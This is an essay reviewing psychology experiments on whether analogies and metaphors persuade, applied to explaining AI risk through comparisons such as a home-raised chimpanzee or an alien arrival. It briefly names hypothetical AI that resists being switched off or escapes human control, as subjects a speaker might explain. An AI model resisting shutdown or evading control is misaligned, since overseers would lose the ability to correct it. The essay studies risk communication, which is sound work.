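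The hint told students only that one of the stories might help, not which one or that the army corresponded to the rays. Most students could work out the correspondence themselves once they knew to look for one. A speaker gives the same kind of hint by saying "AI is like an alien civilisation", but not by telling a parable and leaving the audience to find the application. Without a reminder, someone who understood the chimpanzee analogy at a talk may also not think of it a month later, when a company releases a charming new chatbot.

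The match between the two problems also mattered. Another group read about the same general dividing his army among the same roads, but to stage a parade that would impress a dictator. Only 49% of them found the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. Students in a separate test had rated the two stories about equally likely to suggest that answer. People seem to have used the causes behind the general's plan as well as the plan itself, as structure mapping would predict.

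Reading an analogous story also seems to make people consider fewer alternatives. In the booklet experiment, students without a story proposed an average of 2.12 other solutions, while those who had read about the attack proposed 1.17. In the first group, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% in the second. In a smaller experiment, ten students read a version in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested operating or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of the other students, although the puzzle ruled out an operation. Four of the eight did so only after being prompted to use the story, so this is weak evidence that a bad analogy misleads people by itself. The loss of alternatives is better supported, and it suggests that a listener who thinks of AI as an alien arrival may be slower to think of dangers that involve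 no arrival, such as people gradually handing over decisions.

### What people recall without help

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that people spontaneously use an analogy much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look different on the surface. Critics replied that memorising stories in a laboratory is artificial. According to Gentner's review, people produced many more analogies when they were trying to persuade someone, but they may have been making the analogies up instead of remembering them.

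The researchers Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino tested people who had already seen certain films, such as *Jurassic Park*. They described new situations with the same underlying relations as a film and asked participants to write a persuasive analogy. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. Gentner concludes that people rarely draw an analogy unprompted without surface likeness, though experts get better at noticing the relations alone.

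On the surface, a chatbot resembles a polite, well-read person much more than it resembles a gorilla or, especially, natural selection. Listeners are therefore unlikely to think of a different comparison themselves, which supports Leong's case for offering them one. Specialists may see the parallel with natural selection so easily that they overestimate how obvious it is to everyone else.

### Why a comparison might persuade, and why it might fail

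Structure mapping is mainly a theory of how people understand analogies, and understanding an argument is different from being persuaded by it. One account of persuasion builds directly on the theory, holding that an analogy persuades by making the message easier to understand. If that is right, analogies should mainly persuade people who know the source well and the target badly, and the people who change their minds should also be the ones who can restate the argument. An equally clear literal message should work just as well, and a frightening source should have no advantage over a dull one with the same relations. Better understanding could even reduce agreement if it lets people see that the argument is weak.

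Another account is that listeners transfer their feelings and judgements about the source to AI. They already dread an alien invasion, and some of that dread attaches to AI even if they haven't worked out how the two correspond. If so, worry should rise even among people who can't explain the comparison, and a friendlier source should weaken or reverse the message. Barnett suspects this effect when he asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever. The account is hard to test cleanly because changing the feeling usually changes the evidence too. For example, aliens with a record of kindness are less of a threat, so a listener who worries less about them may be reasoning well.

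The same comparison can fail because the listener rejects the likeness. "We are building AI, and nobody built the aliens" is a reasonable, though limited, reply to Russell's emails. On this account, resistance should be strongest among people who know a lot about AI or already disagree with the speaker, since they can think of the most differences. Limiting the comparison to one aspect, as Barak recommends, should help because it gives listeners less to reject.

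A listener may also agree that an analogy fits at every point and still feel manipulated. The resulting distrust will probably spread to the speaker's other claims, including literal ones. It will probably be worst when the speaker compares AI to something frightening and the listener can easily think of a milder comparison. Limiting the analogy to one aspect would help less here, because the listener objects to the speaker's choice of comparison.

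These processes can all occur in one audience, and even in one person, who may understand the argument better and trust the speaker less. The accounts predict which way people's views will change and whose will change most, but they can't be used to calculate the net effect. Nor can the fortress results, because the rise from 8% to 76% came from students who were solving a puzzle, had no stake in the answer and could see for themselves why converging rays would work. Someone deciding whether AI could escape human control can't check the answer in that way and may have reasons to resist it. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of persuasive messages, the typical advantage of one version over another was far smaller than the rise in the fortress study.

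## Experiments comparing analogies and metaphors with literal messages

Researchers have run roughly a hundred experiments in which some people read a message containing a metaphor and others read a literal version. On average, the metaphorical version had a slight advantage. But many of these experiments changed only a few words, and few tested an analogy used as an argument, such as the gorilla comparison. The analogy helped in some of those few experiments but not in others.

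### The average effect of a metaphor

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), a meta-analysis, combined the results of the experiments available at the time into one estimate. It found that metaphors changed attitudes more than literal language did, by an r of 0.07. According to *Toll Booths on the Information Superhighway?* (Hartman, 2012), this estimate came from 16 studies with 2,344 participants, and few of the studies were about politics. An r of 0.07 is a d of about 0.14, which means the average person who read the metaphor would be more persuaded than about 56% of those who read the literal version. This effect is slightly smaller than the typical effect of a message design choice in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

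The effect rose to an r of 0.42 when a message about a familiar subject used a single new metaphor near the start and did not extend it. That estimate must be imprecise, because there were only 16 studies to divide among the conditions. It also offers little support for explaining AI risk by analogy. A passing remark about gorillas at the start of a talk meets most of the conditions, but AI risk is an unfamiliar subject to most people. The chimpanzee raised at home is also an extended comparison, because the listener has to match the infant, the upbringing and the attack to stages in an AI's development.

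Sopory and Dillard also compared six explanations of why metaphors persuade, including that people enjoy working them out and that they make people less likely to argue back. The results best supported the idea that a metaphor helps people organise the arguments in a message. This fits the view that an analogy persuades by making the message easier to understand.

In a larger meta-analysis, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 experiments on political subjects, published between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants in total. Each experiment included a version without metaphor. An effect counted as positive when people moved in the direction the metaphor implied.

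| Comparison or outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Share of the literal group that the average reader of the metaphor would outscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metaphorical messages | 91 | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Effect on beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 61% |
| Effect on attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 54% |
| Effect on intentions | 10 | 0.10, not clearly different from zero | 54% |

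If people's answers on a 100-point scale of worry had a standard deviation of 25, the overall effect would be a little under 3 points.

The larger effect for metaphorical concepts (0.22) than for metaphorical words (0.04) may not carry over to analogies. An analogy is more than a choice of words, but the "concepts" in these studies were mostly not analogies. One of them is the "game frame", in which a news report treats an election as a contest and concentrates on who is ahead. Brugman and colleagues classed this frame as metaphorical because its name comes from sport, even though such a report need not contain any metaphorical expressions. A reader who learns who is ahead in the polls also gets different information from one who learns what the parties would do in office, so some of the 0.22 may come from the information. The 0.04 is probably closer to the effect of changing the wording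 and leaving the content alone.

Metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something is, than on attitudes, such as support for a policy. Defenders of AI analogies can cite this as evidence that comparisons change what people think is true, though critics can answer that Brugman and colleagues measured movement towards whatever the metaphor implied, whether or not it was accurate. None of the 91 studies measured behaviour, and too few recorded political knowledge to show whether metaphors work better on people who know less about politics.

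The averages also cover studies with opposite results. Hartman describes a 1966 experiment in which speeches ending with violent or sexual metaphors, such as the "rape of western economies", changed more minds than literal versions did. In a 1991 experiment, some Dutch participants read that an extreme party was the fruit of a sick society, and others read that a malfunctioning society had caused it. The metaphor was no more persuasive than the literal version and may have been slightly less so. Hartman suggests that people already had firm opinions about the party. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, cite these two meta-analyses and one by Van Stee (2018), and conclude that the effects are real but small and vary a good deal. They think it is more useful to ask when and for whom a metaphor persuades.

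Their own three experiments, with 1,240 participants in all, illustrate how indirect the process can be. People read an invented newspaper article calling for the United Nations to intervene in a war between two fictional countries. In one version the war might leave the whole region "trapped", in another "entangled", and in a literal version "involved". In the first experiment, readers of the unusual metaphors rated the text as clearer, more believable and better written, at 5.63 out of 7 against 5.28 for the literal version, and people who thought better of the text also thought better of the policy. The two later experiments, which used a shorter article, did not find this indirect effect on support, although the unusual metaphors seemed to increase support by making the text more enjoyable. The metaphors did not improve what people learned in the first experiment, where readers of all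 three versions answered about 80% of factual questions about the article correctly.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor did not include a literal version for comparison. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, while the others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures, and all the students then said what Addison should do about crime.

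The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop its spread through hygiene and public education. Similarly, students who had read crime described as a beast leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, while those who had read it described as a virus leaned more towards reducing poverty and improving schools. Enforcement was the more popular answer overall, so the metaphors changed the balance between two solutions that people already knew.

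Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four online experiments to find the cause. A single word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") was enough to change people's answers. When participants instead had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either word, their answers didn't differ, so just having beasts or viruses in mind wasn't enough. In the last two experiments, participants chose one issue to investigate further, such as schools or the police force. The metaphor influenced this choice when it opened the report but had no effect when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret whatever they read next. If they are right, a speaker who wants the chimpanzee analogy to affect how an audience hears the evidence should give the analogy first.

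Participants didn't seem to notice the metaphor's effect. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, they pointed to the crime statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a similar result when people chose from a list of solutions. The metaphor still affected their choices, and very few of them thought it had mattered. People may name the statistics because numbers seem a more respectable reason than a metaphor. But the finding gives some support to Thane Ruthenis's view that an open comparison is safer than a hidden one.

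Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the same story and added a version without a metaphor. They did not find that the beast and virus metaphors led people to different policies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, responded with two new experiments and three surveys of current opinion on crime. They reported that opinion had shifted since their first studies but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning, and they stressed the need for up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials.

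This is a reasonable scientific answer, but if researchers need fresh surveys and carefully matched texts to find the effect, a speaker can't count on getting it from an ordinary audience. In the 2011 paper, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the influence of a single metaphor as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. That claim now looks too strong to generalise from.

Even if the original finding holds, it is only about how one metaphor compares with another. Brugman and colleagues left the 2011 study out of their meta-analysis because nobody in it read a literal version. The finding is more relevant to Barnett's question about why Cotra chose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever. What AI is compared to may affect which remedy people favour as well as how alarmed they are. Someone who hears AI compared to nuclear weapons might think first of treaties, while someone who hears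 it compared to a child might think of better upbringing.

### Toll booths on the internet

Hartman compared metaphorical and literal versions of an argument about net neutrality, a subject that, like AI risk, is technical and unfamiliar. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike and not charge websites extra for faster delivery. In his first experiment, 88% of the 131 students had never heard of it. All the students read the same three paragraphs of background, followed by a congressman's argument for a law to protect net neutrality. In the metaphorical version, the congressman warned that telecom companies wanted to set up toll booths, and that some companies would get an express lane while the rest waited in line. In the literal version, he warned of fees, fast services and slower connections.

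The toll-booth metaphor made no difference overall, but its effect depended on how much the students knew about politics, which Hartman measured with eight factual questions. Converted to a 100-point scale, predicted support for the law after the toll-booth version was about 60 whatever the student's score. After the literal version, it ranged from 43 among the least knowledgeable students to 70 among the most knowledgeable. The metaphor raised support by 21 points in the first group and lowered it by about 12 in the second, though the evidence for the decrease is weak. Hartman suggests that the better-informed students may have recognised an attempt to persuade them and resisted it, or that the toll booth didn't match how they already understood the issue.

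In a second experiment, with 141 adults, predicted support was 61 after the toll booth metaphor, 47 after the literal argument and 44 with background alone, so the literal argument had almost no effect. This time the metaphor's effect did not depend on political knowledge. Adults who read about the toll booth also found the argument clearer and more convincing, and in Hartman's analysis this accounted for about three quarters of the metaphor's advantage. However, people may call an argument convincing once they agree with its conclusion, so the analysis can't establish which came first.

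These are the most favourable results for metaphor among the studies closest to public communication, and 14 points is a large difference. However, the samples were small. The adults were contacts of Hartman's research assistants and people those contacts had invited, and only 84 of them read either argument. Hartman's two studies also gave conflicting results on whether the advantage is limited to people who know less.

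The two texts differ in more than the metaphor. In the metaphorical text, the companies want "toll booths on the Internet to stand between content providers and their customers", while in the literal one they want to "charge fees on the Internet to connect content providers to their customers". Standing between people is an obstruction and connecting them is a service, so the congressman's complaint is weaker in the literal text. A fairer literal version would have said that the companies want to block customers from websites that don't pay. Some of the 14 points may be due to the accusation of obstruction rather than the metaphor. Anyone testing the gorilla analogy against a literal message would face the same problem, since "we would be at its mercy" and "it would be more capable than us" are both literal but make rather different claims.

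### Doctors, bridges and climate scientists

The clearest result against comparisons comes from a test of messages about expert agreement. In *How to communicate the scientific consensus on climate change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2014) asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Participants then read an unrelated article about a Star Wars series. Everyone except the control group next read a message giving the figure of 97%. All participants then estimated the percentage again.

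Some participants saw only the plain sentence, others saw a pie chart, and the rest saw the sentence after a comparison. One comparison was "If 97% of doctors concluded that your child is sick, would you believe them?" Another used engineers who say that a bridge is unsafe. The researchers called these metaphors, but they are analogies in the sense used here, because the reader is meant to treat climate scientists like the doctors or engineers.

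| Message | People | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 115 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Plain sentence | 87 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 17.9 |
| Pie chart | 102 | 70.7 | 85.1 | 14.4 |
| Sentence with a comparison (average of eight versions) | 800 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 11.9 |

Every message worked, but the comparisons did significantly worse than the plain sentence and the pie chart. It made no clear difference whether the comparison used doctors or engineers, came with a picture, or asked what readers would do rather than what they would believe. People who saw a comparison also remembered the 97% figure less accurately.

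van der Linden and colleagues used one of the cleaner designs, because both groups read the same literal sentence and only one group also read a comparison. They also followed the advice from Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis by using a single new comparison on a familiar subject, and they placed it first. If those conditions reliably produced an r of 0.42, the comparisons should have done well.

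The researchers suggest that a comparison may help less with a simple fact than with a complicated mechanism. Readers can understand 97% without help, and the sick child may distract them from the number. It is harder to explain why carbon dioxide keeps building up in the atmosphere, and climate communicators have had some success comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The same distinction seems sensible for AI. A speaker can simply state that many leading researchers signed a warning about extinction, but an analogy has more to contribute when explaining why a machine might resist being switched off.

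None of the messages, plain or comparative, significantly changed how much people worried about climate change or how much they wanted others to do about it. The experiment therefore shows which message best conveys a number, but communicators who hope the number will alarm people need separate evidence that it does.

### Longer analogies

In *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017) objected that the one sentence about doctors in the study by van der Linden and colleagues may have been too short for the analogy to work. They wrote passages of about 350 words instead. One compared climate change to a disease, with the reader as the patient's guardian. In another, the reader was protecting a house against fire and flood, and in a third, the reader was a juror at a trial. A control passage covered climate change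 without any analogy.

Raimi and colleagues also had a different aim. Besides checking whether people knew facts about climate change, they asked about seven points that matter for deciding what to do, including whether climate change will get worse if nobody acts, whether it is hard to reverse, how uncertain the damage is, and whether preventing it involves trade-offs. Such points also come up in arguments about AI, where people have to decide under uncertainty and a mistake might be permanent.

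In two experiments, the analogies did not improve knowledge of climate facts. People found the disease analogy helpful, and it made them somewhat more likely to recognise several of the seven points, but the researchers describe the effects as weak. In the first experiment, with 353 people in the analysis, readers of the disease passage agreed 0.29 points more on a five-point scale that climate change may bring catastrophes greater than any seen before. The disease passage helped conservatives more than liberals. For example, its advantage on whether humans are changing the climate shrank by about 0.28 points with each step from conservative towards liberal on a five-step scale. Liberals mostly accepted these points already, so their agreement could not increase as much.

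Answers to one question cast doubt on whether people were carrying over the structure of the source. Raimi and colleagues predicted that the trial passage would not suggest unprecedented harm, since courts deal with past events. But its readers moved by the same 0.29 points on that question as readers of the disease passage. This may be chance, as the researchers tested many outcomes. It may also be a selection effect, because they dropped 47 people who couldn't say which comparison they had read. A disproportionate number of these had read the trial passage, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually careful readers. The exclusions also show that some people can finish a page-long analogy without noticing what the comparison was.

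Of these two climate studies, one found clear evidence that short analogies harmed the message, and the other found weak evidence that longer ones helped. The longer analogies did best on questions about how to think about a risk, which they were designed to address. Helping an audience with such questions is closer to what a speaker on AI risk needs than helping it remember a percentage.

### Fear without agreement

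Comparisons for AI risk are often frightening, but frightening people may not persuade them. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) gave 126 Americans, half of them conservative Republicans and half liberal Democrats, a short article that either presented climate change as a war or avoided figurative language. The war version made both groups more afraid, especially Republicans, but mainly Democrats became more favourable towards climate action. The researchers had also expected the war version to cause anger, but neither group became angrier.

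The sample is small, so the difference between the parties needs confirming. It fits the account in which listeners transfer feelings from the source to the subject, and it shows that listeners can take on the feeling without adopting the policy view the speaker hoped for.

### What listeners think of the speaker

Sopory and Dillard found that, on average, metaphors had practically no effect on how competent the speaker seemed (r = −0.01) or on judgements of the speaker's character (r = −0.02), and made the speaker seem very slightly more dynamic (r = 0.06). These results don't bear out critics' expectation that AI analogies damage the speaker's credibility. They also count against the idea that metaphors persuade by making the speaker look more credible.

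Some kinds of metaphor may reduce trust in the speaker even if an average across many kinds does not show it. The most likely to do so is the rebuttal analogy, which answers an opponent by applying their reasoning to a case where it looks absurd. Russell's chimpanzee reply to Kevin Kelly and the sceptics' remark about calculators are examples. Both make a logical point in one sentence, but they also make the opponent look foolish, which a near-literal metaphor such as the toll booth does not. Listeners who already sympathise with the opponent may well resent this. A fair test would compare the analogy with an equally direct literal rebuttal, since people may dislike any speaker who tells an opponent they are wrong.

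Another problem is that someone who reads one short text in an experiment and then rates its writer has little reason to think of a friendlier comparison, such as Barnett's golden retriever, whereas in a public debate an opponent will supply one.

### Whether rhetoric can replace evidence

Recent experiments with chatbots test how well attempts to persuade work without evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model restated the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the belief in a discussion with them, and they rated their confidence again. In two experiments of this kind from 2024, the same researchers had found drops in belief with d values of 0.79 and 1.15.

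To find out why the conversations worked, the researchers changed one feature at a time. In the first new experiment, with 1,290 people, they told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or to keep its replies short, which roughly halved their length. None of these changes made much difference. In the second experiment, with 903 people, replacing the conversation with a single message written for the participant did not substantially weaken the effect. The only change that did was telling the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, although it could still say that the theory was false.

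The researchers also used AI models to rate each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, including storytelling and building rapport. Factual argument was associated with larger drops in belief, but rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so the AI may have used more facts against theories that are easier to refute.

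The results make it unlikely that rhetoric alone accounts for most of the persuasion, at least with conspiracy theories. They also suggest that communicators worry too much about sounding neutral or friendly and too little about having a good answer to the listener's reasons. For someone explaining AI risk, that would mean finding out whether a listener doubts that AI will become very capable or doubts that very capable AI would do harm, and then giving evidence on that point.

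But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of analogy. The AI was free to use comparisons in the versions that contained facts. When told to avoid reasoning, it may have left out analogies as well as evidence, because an analogy can itself be a piece of reasoning. The paper's results could all be correct even if comparisons make facts easier to take in.

Conspiracy theories also differ from AI risk because they are about past events, so the AI could often answer them with records and expert findings. The claim that people might lose control of a future AI is a forecast, so a speaker still has to use an abstract argument or a comparison to connect today's evidence to it.

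With a small change, the same method could test that step. One group would talk to an AI that gave the evidence and the argument about future systems in literal terms. A second group would get the same evidence and argument plus an analogy, and a third would get the analogy without the evidence.

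## Experiments on how people with different reasoning styles respond

Chris Leong argued for analogies on the premise that strong abstract thinkers are common on the EA Forum and rare elsewhere. Others who explain AI risk share this intuition. When a LessWrong user posted simplified explanations for lay readers, a drama teacher and trivia host replied that perhaps ten of the about 100 people they met regularly could understand the texts in 20 seconds. This guess doesn't separate ability from vocabulary or patience. Psychologists have studied more directly whether people will reason from premises they are given.

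### Luria's villagers

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and what is now Kyrgyzstan, where collective farms and schools were quickly changing the older way of life. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes interviews with five groups, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women who had studied for two or three years and were entering a teachers' school. His team talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the problems gradually, as a kind of riddle.

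Some of the riddles were syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. In one, the interviewer said that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that the islands of Novaya Zemlya are in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager answered that there are different sorts of bears, and that he had only ever seen a black one. When the interviewer pressed him, he said he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear, but he couldn't say himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered the expected answer.

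Villagers hesitated over familiar subjects too. When told that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, some said they had never been to England and didn't know whether cotton grew there. It took a long discussion, and a request from the interviewer to go by his words alone, before they reluctantly agreed that cotton couldn't grow there.

Luria gave three reasons. The villagers mistrusted premises that didn't come from their own experience. They took a statement such as "all bears are white" as a report about some bears rather than all of them. As a result, they read the problem as separate sentences with no logical connection. Luria reported that the villagers reasoned very well about matters that concerned them directly, and he did not think them unintelligent. People with some schooling, even a year or two, drew the expected conclusions immediately.

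Taken at face value, this supports Leong's premise for people who never went to school. But most people who hear a talk about AI today did go to school, and if a year or two is enough, they can already do what the villagers declined to do.

### What the refusals meant

Luria's results may not show an inability. Michael Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's study, praised the interviews but doubted the conclusion. Luria thought schooling and collective work had given people new modes of thought. Cole was more inclined to think people already had these modes and had learned to apply them to an odd situation, in which a stranger poses problems and wants answers based only on what the stranger has said. Cole and Scribner (1974) had described people in Liberia who answered experimental problems arbitrarily or from general knowledge. They called these "perhaps sensible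 ways of handling the task", though different ways of solving it.

The villagers may also have had reasons to be careful. A commenter on Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* pointed out that the villagers faced officials from far away asking what looked like trick questions, and that the safest reply was to stick to what they had seen themselves. In another of Luria's interviews, a man was told that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany. He said there probably were camels in the city, because large cities have Kazakhs or Kirghiz living in them. His argument is valid, but it relies on his own premise that such people keep camels, which he evidently trusted more than the interviewer's premise. James Flynn, who studied the long rise in IQ scores, went further and thought the villagers were correct, since logic alone can't establish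 facts about bears.

*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* reports an experiment that supports the critics. The researchers gave two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling, problems with a premise that was unfamiliar or contradicted everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups fell back on what they knew, as Luria's villagers had. When told to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions by the premises. Harris and colleagues, in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, likewise found that a make-believe setting removed the difference in reasoning between five-year-olds in school and five-year-olds who had never attended.

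If one instruction can make that much difference, people probably just hadn't understood what the questioner wanted. This is encouraging for explaining AI risk, but it doesn't favour analogies in particular. "Imagine a distant planet" is closer to the opening of a science fiction story than to an analogy, because the listener doesn't apply any conclusion about the planet to Earth. So the result gives some support to using an invented story about AI itself, an alternative that Leong's argument leaves out.

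People can also reason correctly from a premise without believing it. A listener may imagine a machine that resists being switched off, work out what would follow, and still ask who has seen such a machine. The villager who wanted to hear from an old man who had seen a white bear was asking for testimony. An analogy with chimpanzees provides none, but a documented incident or a warning from a trusted expert meets at least part of that request.

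### Four cards

Schooled people also fail at abstract reasoning. The best-known demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

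The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number behind it. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students whom Wason tested got this right, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Wason tried explaining to people, with examples, that they shouldn't read the rule backwards. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* notes that very few gave a fully correct answer even then, and that the puzzle can be hard for people with substantial training in logic.

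Another version of the task has the same logic but uses the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". The cards show a beer, a cola, an age of 25 and an age of 16. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments that used abstract rules, everyday rules, and rules about what people may or must do.

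| Kind of rule | Example | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday | A rule linking destinations to means of transport | 44 | 29% |
| Permission or obligation | A person drinking beer must be over 19 | 80 | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who chose an unusual combination of cards, so the true success rates are lower. For the standard abstract version, *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports a typical success rate of around 10%.

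The table doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation, that familiar content makes reasoning easier. Defenders of analogies could use that explanation, since an analogy replaces unfamiliar content with familiar content. But journeys are as familiar as beer, and rules about them raise the success rate by only ten points. Ragni and colleagues report that some permission rules, such as one about postage on letters, helped only people who already knew the rule, while others helped people whether or not they knew it.

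Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have a more specific explanation. They think natural selection equipped people to notice cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, argue that this ability doesn't respond to violations that are accidental or don't benefit the violator, a pattern that is hard to explain by familiarity. To see whether the ability depends on growing up in an industrial society, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002), in *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, tried the task with people in the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening. Cosmides and Tooby's research group, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, presents the result as support for the view that the ability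 is typical of the whole species. Other psychologists explain the same pattern by general rules about permission that people learn from experience. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and called that number embarrassing, so it would be unwise to base advice to speakers on any one of them.

The usual answer may not be a mistake. *Optimal data selection* argues that people treat the puzzle as a scientist might, looking for evidence that makes the rule more or less probable, and that the most common choices are rational by that standard.

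Whatever the right theory, the beer problem is easier even though it isn't an analogy. The rule and the question are both about drinkers, so nobody has to apply a conclusion about drinkers to letters and numbers. A speaker might likewise state a literal point about AI as a rule that somebody could break. For example, a company tells its AI agents that they may open customers' files only if an engineer has approved. Most listeners would presumably know to check the agents that opened files and the agents that had no approval. This may or may not help people understand the larger risk, but it would be easy to test against the chimpanzee analogy.

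### A scale and not a type of person

Psychologists measure reasoning style on a scale, although Leong's wording suggests that people are either strong abstract thinkers or not. One such measure is of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer. In the standard example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is five cents. A person's score is the number of such problems they solve, and researchers have to decide what score counts as "reflective".

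Many people also do badly on tests of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers such as probabilities. On one test, people have to pick the largest of three risks (1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and turn 20 out of 100 into a percentage. *Numeracy and risk literacy* cites a study in which more than 40% of American patients got most of the items wrong. A speaker who quotes experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe as a percentage should expect part of the audience to have trouble with the number itself.

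Checking a tempting answer, converting a fraction and following a general premise to its conclusion are related but different skills, and the selection task shows that the same person can apply a logical rule to beer and fail to apply it to letters. People who solve the abstract card puzzle are rare, and by that standard many of the forum's users are probably not strong abstract thinkers either. But the distant-planet experiment suggests that most people can follow a short general argument if they understand that they are being asked to, so "rare" is the wrong word for that ability.

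### Whether reasoning style changes the effect of an analogy

Even if many people find abstract arguments hard, Leong's conclusion holds only if analogies help those people more than they help others. Researchers call such a difference an interaction.

Many patients can't make sense of the statistics on a screening test or a treatment, so some health researchers recommend using pictures or comparisons instead of numbers. Galesic and García-Retamero's *Using analogies to communicate information about health risks* examines comparisons for this purpose. Researchers in this field want patients to make informed choices, so a comparison succeeds if it helps a patient understand the test better, even if the patient then turns it down.

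Research on visual aids shows why low ability alone may not identify who benefits. García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer studied a representative national sample in the United States and found that visual aids were most useful to people who were poor with numbers but good at reading graphs. Analogies may also require some skill to use, because the listener has to work out what corresponds to what. Someone who struggles with Russell's shutdown argument might struggle just as much to see which features of a chimpanzee matter in an analogy.

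Other experiments tested whether a metaphor's effect depends on people's motives. *Epistemic motives moderate the effect of metaphoric framing on attitudes* (Landau, Keefer and Rothschild, 2014) first found signs that people who read about a company's bankruptcy described as a car accident used their knowledge of accidents to interpret the bankruptcy. In the later studies, this happened only when the metaphor served a motive related to knowledge, such as a wish for certainty, consistency or accuracy. An earlier paper by some of the same psychologists, *Exploring metaphor's epistemic function* (Keefer, Landau and colleagues), also linked the effect of metaphors to uncertainty.

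This account of who will rely on a comparison differs from Leong's, because wanting certainty is not the same as lacking ability. A physicist who badly wants to know how AI will turn out might rely on the chimpanzee comparison more than a bus driver who is content to wait and see. Because almost everyone is uncertain about AI risk, comparisons may have more influence here than on subjects where people feel they already know the answer.

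The motive needn't have anything to do with knowledge either. *Evidence That Self-Relevant Motives and Metaphoric Framing Interact* reports an experiment on American attitudes to immigration. A stronger motive to protect one's own body from contamination led to harsher attitudes to immigrants when the text described the country as a body than when it described the country literally. The metaphor connected readers' worries about their own bodies to immigration, but there is no reason to think it helped them understand immigration better. Similarly, an audience that has just heard about a dangerous epidemic might respond more strongly to a comparison of AI with an engineered virus, and a speaker who saw only the increase in concern could mistake it for better understanding.

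*"Undoing" a Rhetorical Metaphor* (Landau, Keefer and Swanson, 2017) compared rebuttals that criticised or ignored a metaphor with rebuttals that kept it and drew out a different implication. People were more persuaded by the rebuttal that extended the metaphor when the metaphor had done more to help them understand the issue. Barnett's golden retriever is a rebuttal of this kind, because it keeps the comparison of an AI to an animal in the house but changes the animal. If the result carries over, the retriever should work best on the listeners whom the chimpanzee helped most, so a speaker who uses the chimpanzee should have an answer to the retriever ready.

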